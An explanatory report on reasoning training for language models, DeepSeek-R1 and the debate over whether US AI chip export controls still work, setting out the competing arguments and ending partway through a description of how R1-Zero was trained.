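# Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the effectiveness of AI chip export controls

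## What reasoning training is and why the United States restricts AI chips

Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a rule or a program checks each result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the correct ones. OpenAI made the method widely known in September 2024 with a model called o1. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under controls that require a licence to supply such chips, or the tools to make them, to China and some other countries. R1 started a dispute over whether these export controls still work.

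### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It computes its predictions using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model processes a huge collection of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly more accurate. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model holds a great deal of grammar, fact and computer code, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with a list of further questions instead of an answer.

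All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. The reward can come from human judgements, which developers have long used to make chatbots helpful and polite. Some tasks don't need a human judge, such as mathematical problems with an answer key or programming problems with tests. Reinforcement learning on these tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

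Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers often measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. For about a decade, the most dependable way to improve a model was to use more compute in pre-training. Extra compute lets developers train a network with more parameters on more text. A larger network can represent finer patterns, and more text contains more patterns to learn. Researchers found that performance improves along fairly regular curves, called scaling laws, as training compute grows. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) reported in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled roughly every six months since 2010.

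Scaling laws are empirical regularities in direct measures such as a model's error in predicting text. Pilz and his co-authors distinguish these measures from capabilities, the real-world problems a model can solve, which can appear abruptly and are harder to forecast. A developer can therefore estimate fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce the prediction error, but can predict much less reliably what the resulting model will be able to do.

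### The turn to reasoning in 2024

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that the company had trained o1 to do this by large-scale reinforcement learning. It compared o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, on the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem (pass@1). In simulated contests on the programming site Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

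The improvement was uneven. In blind comparisons, human judges preferred o1-preview, an early version, by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some ordinary writing tasks. This fits the training method, which depends on checkable answers and so should help most on tasks that have them.

OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, which is the compute a model uses while answering. The company's charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies the amount of compute by the same factor. Repeated attempts are another form of test-time compute. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem raised o1's score from 74% to 83%. Using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

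OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, so its results cannot show whether these gains required a larger base model. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) inferred that OpenAI took an existing model such as GPT-4o, gave it time to think, and rewarded it for correct answers to hard problems. DeepSeek's experiments offer cleaner evidence, because the company published its model's scores before and after the training. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) report that reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's existing base model from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same AIME. They add that researchers who had tried similar methods two years earlier got much poorer results, which they attributed to weaker base models. If those researchers are right, reasoning training still depends on a good deal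 of pre-training.

Reasoning training also shifts some of the demand for compute from training models to running them. A model that writes several thousand words of reasoning before each reply occupies a chip for longer than one that replies immediately. A laboratory can therefore save compute on pre-training and still need many chips to serve its users.

### Distillation and open weights

A laboratory can gain from another's training without repeating it. In distillation, developers train a student model on answers from a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The teacher's written solutions show the student each step, whereas a verifiable reward reflects only whether the final answer is correct. A small number of examples can be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Because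 distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly produce models that surpass the best ones. But it can spread their abilities quickly, even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret, because the student needs only the answers.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, users send their questions to the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor users or cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up that control because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A model can be open-weight without being open-source. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its methods but, as Mercer and colleagues point out, withheld the training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model needs chips to run it, but not the much larger number used to create it.

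### What AI chips do and who makes them

Running a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are well suited to this and are the main kind of AI chip.

In training, thousands of chips work on a single job and constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. In inference, which means running the model for users, the model generates its answer one small piece of text at a time. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each piece, so memory speed is often the bottleneck. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim call high memory bandwidth essential for inference in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), and they want export rules to cover chips that are slower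 at arithmetic but have fast memory. Reinforcement learning for reasoning involves both kinds of work, because the model must generate a vast number of trial answers during training.

Laboratories also use chips for experiments that never become products. Lin and Heim compare the process to chemistry, where a researcher tries and discards many mixtures before settling on a formula. A model's final training run can therefore use a small part of the compute needed to develop it.

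Few firms can make the leading chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the GPUs that dominate the American market for AI data-centre chips, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. As McKenna (2025) notes in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, TSMC depends on equipment makers, most importantly the Dutch firm ASML. A newcomer would need equally specialised skill at each of these stages, as well as software that lets programmers use the chips well.

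China's main contender is the electronics company Huawei. Lin and Heim put the performance of its 2022 Ascend 910B chip at only 1.2 times that of the first Ascend 910, while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. The concentration of the industry gives the United States leverage. All high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States, and China has no domestic substitutes of equal quality, according to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls*. American rules can therefore apply to chips that foreign companies make abroad.

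### The controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, announced the controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules required licences for certain advanced chips and for items destined for Chinese supercomputers. They also covered chip-making equipment and some foreign-made products. Americans needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Licence applications to ship to Chinese-owned factories above set technical thresholds faced a "presumption of denial". The US government has revised the rules several times since.

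The bureau justified the controls on national security and foreign policy grounds. It said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction; to plan and make military decisions faster and more accurately; and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, also pointed to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to its use of these capabilities to track its own citizens.

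Three weeks before the announcement, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he recalled that the United States had once been content to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but said that for foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips, it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". The bureau quoted that phrase when it briefed the public on the new rules on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

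### Stopping, delaying and limiting use

None of these statements specified a level of AI performance that China must not reach. People's judgements of the controls therefore depend on whether they think the aim is to stop a capability, delay it, or limit how widely it is used.

A control meant to stop a capability fails as soon as one Chinese laboratory attains it. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), an essay from a Washington think tank, presents the October rules in roughly this way, as a design to "freeze" China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. For AI models the aim is hard to achieve, because a given level of performance gets cheaper every year. Pilz and colleagues express this as

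p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money a developer invests in training compute, f_h converts the money into calculations, f_a converts the calculations into performance, and p is the performance that results. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. As they improve, the investment needed for any fixed p falls, and more developers can afford it. The paper's example is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

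The same improvements also let a developer with more chips train better models, so it can stay ahead while others reach its old results. An export control meant to delay other developers relies on this lead. The frontier gap measures the delay as the time between when the leaders first reached a level of performance and when another group's best model matched it.

Lin and Heim estimate that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present results in a little over two years, if it learned of every improvement and its supply of chips stayed the same. Distillation could shorten that time considerably. The lead also shrinks where performance has a ceiling, because a leader close to full marks on a test has little room to improve.

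Export controls can also aim to limit how much China uses AI. Ball doubted that they could ever have kept a single Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark score, and argued that they work by denying China "an AI computing ecosystem", because the economic and military benefits of AI come from running models for millions or billions of people. A country could have an excellent model but too few chips to use it throughout its economy and armed forces. Chip supplies, waiting times and the number of users a company can serve are evidence of whether the controls achieve this aim, while a model's test scores have little bearing on it.

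### January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025), an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1. The company claimed that R1 performed as well as o1, and published the weights under a licence that allows anyone to use and distil the model commercially. On 27 January Nvidia's shares closed 16.86% lower. The fall erased $589 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors were alarmed by DeepSeek's statement that it had trained V3, the earlier model from which it made R1, for less than $6 million on chips of reduced capability. They reasoned that if good models needed so little, demand for Nvidia's products might be near its peak. Analysts at the investment firm Cantor rejected this the same day and predicted that progress in AI would leave the industry "wanting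 more compute, not less", as NBC DFW reported. The shares recovered, and by 6 October 2026 they were at a record high that valued Nvidia at nearly $6 trillion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Share prices reflect expected sales, so they could not settle whether efficient reasoning training lets a laboratory with few advanced chips keep up with laboratories that have many. R1 had raised that question for governments, because the answer affects whether controls on those chips still achieve any of their aims.

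## Three views of what DeepSeek-R1 means for chip controls

Within two weeks of R1's release, commentators had drawn opposite lessons from it. Some thought efficient training had defeated the export controls, and that a shortage of chips was even helping Chinese engineers improve. Others thought chips now mattered more than before, because reasoning models get better as laboratories spend more compute on them. A third group cared more about how much AI China could run than about whether it could match a particular model. Nearly everyone accepts that training gets cheaper every year and that DeepSeek's engineers did impressive work, but they disagree about who gains most from the savings.

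### Efficient training defeats the controls

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, appeared nine days after R1. It argued that the controls gave DeepSeek's engineers a reason to use chips efficiently. American companies such as Amazon and Meta were spending billions on computing facilities, on the assumption that more compute always produces better models, and had little reason to use their chips sparingly. DeepSeek's engineers could not get a leading model by adding more of the best chips, so they worked on training methods instead. If the company's reported costs were accurate, the commentary concluded, the controls had in some respects achieved the opposite of their purpose.

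According to Brookings, the controls already had two weaknesses. Chinese buyers could get restricted chips on a black market, and they could rent computing power in other countries. Better enforcement could in principle fix both, but it should also increase the pressure that scarcity puts on engineers to do more with less compute. The commentary also predicted that China would inevitably learn to make leading chips itself, and would then have plentiful compute as well as the efficient methods it had developed while compute was scarce. It argued that the United States would do better to invest at home and outpace its rivals than to try to hold them back.

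Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, reaches the same verdict on market grounds. He says that China will build AI with or without American chips, so a ban only shifts its purchases to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which gain the customers they need to grow. AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) quotes him telling reporters in May 2025 that the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development". By then, Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to 50%, from nearly 95% at the start of Joe Biden's presidency. Five months later Huang put it at zero, according to Ma's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia* (2026) reports his view that China already has AI and that the open question is "whether one of the world's largest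 AI markets will run on American ...".

Nvidia's loss of market share shows that the controls hurt the company, but not that Chinese AI advanced faster than it would have with Nvidia's chips. Later events give Huang's prediction some support, though. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, a model optimised for Huawei's chips, as Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek reportedly did so at the Chinese government's direction, so Beijing's wish for self-reliance may explain the move just as well as the controls do. Huawei also needs chipmaking equipment, which extra demand cannot by itself supply. At RAND, Lin and Heim argue that the separate controls on this equipment are causing Huawei to fall further behind.

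*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much a laboratory can improve its models with a fixed supply of chips, which neither Huang nor the Brookings commentary does. It divides improvements in algorithms into compute-independent advances, which bring similar gains in small and large training runs, and compute-dependent advances, which help in large runs but do little, or even harm, in small ones. A country cut off from new chips could keep getting the compute-independent gains but would miss many of the compute-dependent ones.

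To compare advances, the researchers use a ratio called compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C_b / C_e,

where C_b is the compute that a baseline model needs to reach some level of performance and C_e is the compute that the improved model needs to reach the same level. A gain of 2 means that the improvement halves the compute required, and a gain below 1 means that it wastes compute.

For their experiment, they trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, which were small versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They added one technique at a time to the baseline and counted the steps the altered model needed to match the baseline's final prediction error. If the altered model never matched it, they counted the steps the baseline had needed to reach the altered model's best result. Several of the techniques change attention,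 the part of the network that relates each word to the words before it.

| Technique | What it does | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encodes how far apart words are | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
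| FlashAttention | Moves less data between a chip's memories | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares parts of the attention calculation to save memory | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some earlier words | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Together, the three compute-independent techniques let the smaller model match the baseline with less than a third of the compute. FlashAttention hardly changes the number of calculations, but it cut the larger model's training time by about a third, from 484 minutes to 320. The two compute-dependent techniques harmed the smaller model's results and had little net effect on the larger model's, as the researchers had expected. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but cannot stop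 it, because researchers could keep improving models even if the supply of compute stopped growing.

Their evidence for this is real but narrow. The combined gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size, which is some evidence against the idea that such gains hold at every scale. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the larger test model. The experiment also covered only pre-training. It left out reinforcement learning and all methods that improve a model while it answers, so it cannot show how far a laboratory with few chips can take the reasoning training that made R1 famous.

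The researchers' survey of past advances also offers some support for controls. From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few parts of a large network for each word. Both are compute-dependent. The compute-independent techniques they reviewed gained at most 1.7 by the same measure. DeepSeek used mixture of experts in V3, so some of its efficiency came from a method that works best in large training runs. For this reason, Sanderson and colleagues accept that controls are "not entirely futile." They add that laboratories with many chips can run more experiments, which lets them search more widely for improvements that work at any scale.

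### Chips matter more as reasoning training grows

Supporters of the controls start from the same fall in costs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American laboratory that makes the Claude models, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that laboratories spend the savings on better models. He published the essay the week after R1 came out. In his example, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. A new method that doubles efficiency cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million. A laboratory with $100 million will still spend it all, because a model that solves more than 60% of the tasks is worth far more than the $50 million the laboratory could save.

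Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given performance was falling about fourfold a year. He judged V3 to be weaker than the leading American models of a year earlier, by about a factor of two in compute. On those figures, training V3 for one-eighth of what those models cost would have been ordinary progress. He wrote that the new element was a Chinese company being first to show the expected saving.

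Amodei argued that DeepSeek could produce R1 because reasoning training was new. In early 2025, laboratories were still spending little on reinforcement learning, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million produced very large gains. Any company with a strong base model could afford that. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would pass quickly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Laboratories without enough chips would then be unable to keep up.

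Amodei's case for the controls depends on how far that growth goes. He expected AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought a smuggler might hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth. If well-enforced controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might extend their lead by using AI to build better AI. If China did get the chips, he feared that it would direct more talent and money to military uses and could take a commanding lead. This argument rests on a forecast of what much larger systems will need, so it could not be tested with R1.

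Lin and Heim answer the claim about scarcity more directly in their RAND commentary. They write that American companies also work constantly on efficiency and so produce smaller and cheaper models. Scarcity may encourage clever methods, but it limits the experiments that lead to them and the scale at which a laboratory can use them. If having less compute produced better research, they would expect poorly equipped startups to lead the field. That comparison is imperfect because startups usually lack money and staff as well as chips, but it does identify a weakness in the Brookings argument. The argument explains why DeepSeek looked for savings, but not why a richer laboratory would fail to find or copy them.

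Lin and Heim also point to timing. DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began, and it reported training V3 on H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rules, but Lin and Heim say it matched the performance of the restricted H100. The Commerce Department did not ban the H800 until October 2023. If the department had banned it sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20. The H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20. On this reading, R1 shows what a laboratory could do with chips it obtained before the rules became strict, and reasoning models make the chips it lacks more valuable. A company with enough chips to serve more users can also collect more data for training its next model.

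*DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, develops the point about time. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and reach users, while China may buy only chips near the level of the H100. The gap between permitted and leading chips should therefore widen as Chinese stockpiles age. The essay compares efficient training to making cars travel ten times farther on the same fuel. That would make large oil reserves more valuable, because people would find more uses for oil. The comparison holds if demand for AI grows by more than the saving. It would fail if users were satisfied with a fixed amount of AI, but few people in the dispute expect that.

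Supporters of the controls most often quote Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Foundation for American Innovation treats this as proof that the controls restrict DeepSeek. Sanderson and colleagues quote it too, but stress what DeepSeek achieved anyway. Liang made the remark before R1 appeared, so it is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted more chips but weak evidence that the shortage would keep it from competing. Amodei doubted that DeepSeek was much more constrained than American laboratories at that time. If he was right, a chip shortage cannot explain DeepSeek's efficiency, and the controls had not yet affected the company much.

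How well the controls work also depends on what would have happened without them. In written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Gregory Allen (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, asked where matters would stand if the Biden administration had not blocked exports of advanced AI chips. A Chinese success that looks like a failure of the controls may still be smaller or later than it would have been in an open market. The Foundation for American Innovation described such a market in January 2025, just after China had announced a plan to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure. It predicted that tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips would flow to China, and that state-owned companies and the armed forces would hoard them in case the controls returned. China could then use its looser rules on energy and construction to overtake the United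 States. Nobody can observe this scenario, so how persuasive it is depends on how quickly one thinks China could have put the chips to work.

By April 2026 supporters had more than a year of further evidence. McGuire argued in the Council on Foreign Relations article that DeepSeek's V4 showed the American lead holding at roughly seven months, and that limits on China's compute had helped to maintain that lead. He noted that DeepSeek itself admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. He also cited American officials' assertion that the company had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and accusations that it had distilled American models. He thought the United States could extend its lead from months to years if it closed these loopholes. A steady gap fits this account, but it could also reflect American advantages in money or research staff. Crediting the controls with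 the lead requires separate evidence that a lack of chips held the Chinese laboratories back.

### Controls limit use more than capability

A third group of arguments assumes that capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues, in the 2023 paper whose formula for performance appeared earlier, explain why this happens and why the leader can still stay ahead. They distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect reduces the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect increases the performance that a given investment can achieve.

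Suppose one laboratory has 10 units of compute, another has 100, and training a model with some new capability requires 40. At first, only the larger laboratory can train it. Better methods then make each unit four times as effective. The access effect is that the smaller laboratory can now train a model with that capability, because doing so requires only 10 units. The performance effect is that the larger laboratory can train a model that was previously beyond everyone's reach, because its 100 units now do work that would have required 400. The smaller laboratory also benefits from the performance effect, since its 10 units now do the work of 40, but it still has only a tenth of the larger laboratory's compute.

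The effect of that factor on quality depends on how performance grows with compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, in line with the pattern in OpenAI's charts for o1. If the laboratories start with scores of 10 and 20, the fourfold improvement takes them to about 16 and 26, and the difference is still 10 points. If the test has a maximum score of 20, however, the larger laboratory stays at 20 while the smaller one rises to about 16, and the difference shrinks to about 4 points. Pilz and colleagues give handwritten digit recognition as an example of such a performance ceiling. Programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and later progress made little practical difference.

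The example assumes that both laboratories keep the same number of chips and learn of every improvement. The next table relaxes those assumptions and measures compute by the work it could do before the improvement.

| Change | Laboratory with 10 units | Laboratory with 100 units | Lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| Efficiency rises fourfold for both | 40 | 400 | 10 times |
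| The same, and the larger laboratory doubles its chips | 40 | 800 | 20 times |
| Only the larger laboratory learns the new methods | 10 | 400 | 40 times |
| Scarcity leads the smaller laboratory to an eightfold gain, while the larger gains fourfold | 80 | 400 | 5 times |
| The larger laboratory copies the eightfold gain | 80 | 800 | 10 times |

Pilz and colleagues thought that leaders would tend to pull further ahead, as in the third and fourth rows. Large developers had been raising their spending faster than others and had become more secretive about their methods. For example, OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. The row with a fivefold lead represents the Brookings argument. Efficiency alone can defeat the controls only if scarcity keeps leading to methods that richer laboratories do not find or copy. DeepSeek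 publishes descriptions of its methods, which makes them easier to copy.

Export controls limit how much compute a laboratory has, but they do not stop efficiency from rising. At the pace Lin and Heim estimate, the smaller laboratory in the example would wait 16 months for its fourfold improvement. By this reasoning, controls can lengthen such a wait but are unlikely to prevent a capability permanently.

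The number of chips a laboratory has also limits how many people can use its model. Suppose that both laboratories now have equally good models and devote all their chips to running them. The larger one can produce ten times as many answers. More efficient methods of running models help both, so the ratio stays the same, even if both models have reached the highest possible score on every test. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that, near a performance ceiling, an organisation with more chips can still defend itself by running more or faster copies of a model. Dean Ball's argument about denying China a computing ecosystem also belongs to this group.

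Michael Horowitz, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the fullest argument for putting adoption first. In April 2026 he agreed that V4 trailed the best American models but called the frontier gap "the wrong question". He argued that a technology adds to a country's wealth or military strength only when companies and armed forces use it. For that they need models that are good enough and easy to deploy quickly at scale, and they must be able to change how they work. Horowitz thought a cheap second-best model could do more for adoption than an expensive leading one. V4 cost at most a quarter as much to use as its American competitors, and anyone could download it. He expected this to matter most in poorer countries, where users in practice choose among accessible tools rather than among the world's two or three best models.

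His argument has different implications for the controls inside and outside China. A shortage of chips limits how many customers a Chinese company can serve from its own data centres, and how widely Chinese firms and government offices can use AI at home. But a company in Kenya or Brazil that downloads a Chinese model runs it on its own or rented chips, which American limits on sales to China do not affect. If adoption matters most, controls could succeed inside China while Chinese models spread elsewhere. Adoption also depends on factors that chip rules cannot affect, including price and organisations' ability to adapt.

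A lead in capability can be valuable even if others eventually catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that a small advantage can bring large rewards where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading or a court case. A lead also gives governments and companies time to prepare. If the best-equipped laboratories find that their models can detect serious software flaws, they can use those models to repair the flaws before weaker models become able to exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attack can be much easier than defence. The value of a seven-month lead therefore depends on what a country can do in that time, which varies between uses of AI.

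### Commercial interests

Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China. In April 2025 it announced a $5.5 billion write-down after the US government began to require licences for its H20 chip (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). The eventual charge was $4.5 billion, and 24/7 Wall St. reports that the company expected to lose a further $8 billion in H20 revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, valued China's AI market at $50 billion in May 2025 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* describes him as "doubtless talking his agenda and book", meaning that his arguments serve his company's finances.

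American policy has since moved part of the way towards Huang's position, with limited benefit to Nvidia. The US government licensed some sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, but shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 26 July 2026. EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions prevented the company from selling all the chips its licences covered. These restrictions weaken the claim that American permission would be enough to keep China on American platforms. Beijing may prefer a protected market for Huawei whatever Washington does.

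American laboratories stand to benefit from the controls. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the controls restrict DeepSeek's supply of chips, its most important input. American laboratories also buy chips, and the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that lifting the controls would raise prices for American companies because Chinese buyers would bid for the same supply. Amodei wrote that the controls were not a way to avoid competition, and that he thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American AI companies were greatly overstated. His stated concern was military dominance by an authoritarian government. That concern may be sincere, even though the controls would also help Anthropic.

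Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which build AI models and buy large numbers of chips, give general funding to Brookings, a think tank. Brookings says that donations did not influence its commentary, which in any case criticised controls that shield these companies from Chinese competition. Such interests do not make an argument wrong, but they are a stronger reason for caution when a speaker reports facts that outsiders cannot easily check, such as where Nvidia's chips end up or what an American laboratory spent on a model.

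### What Huang and Amodei said in 2026

Huang has changed his account of smuggling but not his main argument. *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News) reports that for years he said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. Before House investigators on 1 December 2026, he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

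Nvidia has also become more willing to accept limits. Huang told the House that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026). The day before, the company announced that firms renting out its chips would have to use a tool that verifies their users' identities and locations, and that it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). But Huang argued in his prepared remarks that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market. He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile-network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. His admission about smuggling concerns enforcement, and it is compatible with believing that licensed sales serve American interests.

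Amodei maintained his position on 27 July 2026, writing that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", as EconoTimes reports, and Anthropic called for stronger action against smuggling. His January 2025 essay had focused on chips. A ban on chips alone gives Huawei customers, so adding equipment answers part of Huang's case by making it harder for Huawei to supply those customers.

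### The factual questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about aims, and no evidence can settle whether delaying a rival is worth the cost to American companies. Much of the rest depends on questions of fact:

- What did R1 cost, once one counts its base model, the failed experiments and the chips DeepSeek already owned? A small total would support the claim that efficient training defeats the controls.
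- Does reinforcement learning give a model new abilities, or does it draw out what the model learned in pre-training? If it mainly draws them out, a laboratory still needs enough chips to train a strong base model.
- How much does a larger reinforcement-learning budget buy? Amodei's prediction that the crossover would end requires gains that continue as spending rises from millions of dollars to billions.
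- How much of China's progress comes from distilling American models? A laboratory that relies on a stronger teacher has not shown that it could reach the same level alone with few chips.
- How far do Chinese models trail American ones, and is the gap growing? A shrinking gap would be hard to reconcile with McGuire's account, and a widening one with the Brookings argument.
- How did Chinese laboratories get their chips? Stricter rules can help if most came through loopholes that the United States has closed or could close. They will help less if buyers find a new route each time.
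- What has the shortage of chips prevented Chinese companies from doing? Delayed models would support the case that controls slow development, while waiting lists and limits on customers would support the case that they restrict use.
- Can Chinese open-weight models spread abroad without Chinese chips? If they can, China could do well in the competition for adoption even if the controls work as intended at home.

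## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and what it cost

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from the same base model. R1-Zero was an experiment in training by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions for the model to imitate. R1 was the finished product, and its training combined reinforcement learning with supervised examples, some of which came from R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how the company built both. DeepSeek released the paper's first version with the models in January 2025. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September, with a supplement that disclosed the cost of the reasoning training for the first time.

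### R1-Zero

Training began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3. DeepSeek's researchers skipped the usual step of fine-tuning the base model on written solutions before applying reinforcement learning. They suspected that human solutions, which often omit the checking and rethinking behind them, would limit the methods the model tried. They gave the model only a short template with an instruction to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between a pair of markers. The template contained no advice on how to reason.

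The training was a loop of 10,400 steps. In each step:

1. The training software picked 32 questions whose answers a program could check.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, 512 in all. It picked its words partly at random, so the answers differed.
3. A program gave every answer a reward.
4. An algorithm called GRPO compared the 16 rewards for each question, then adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

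Over the whole run, the model generated about 5.3 million answers. Each could be up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, a limit the researchers doubled after step 8,200. To save time, the model generated 8,192 answers at once, enough for 16 steps. By the last of those steps, its weights had changed 15 times since it generated the answers, and GRPO has to account for this.

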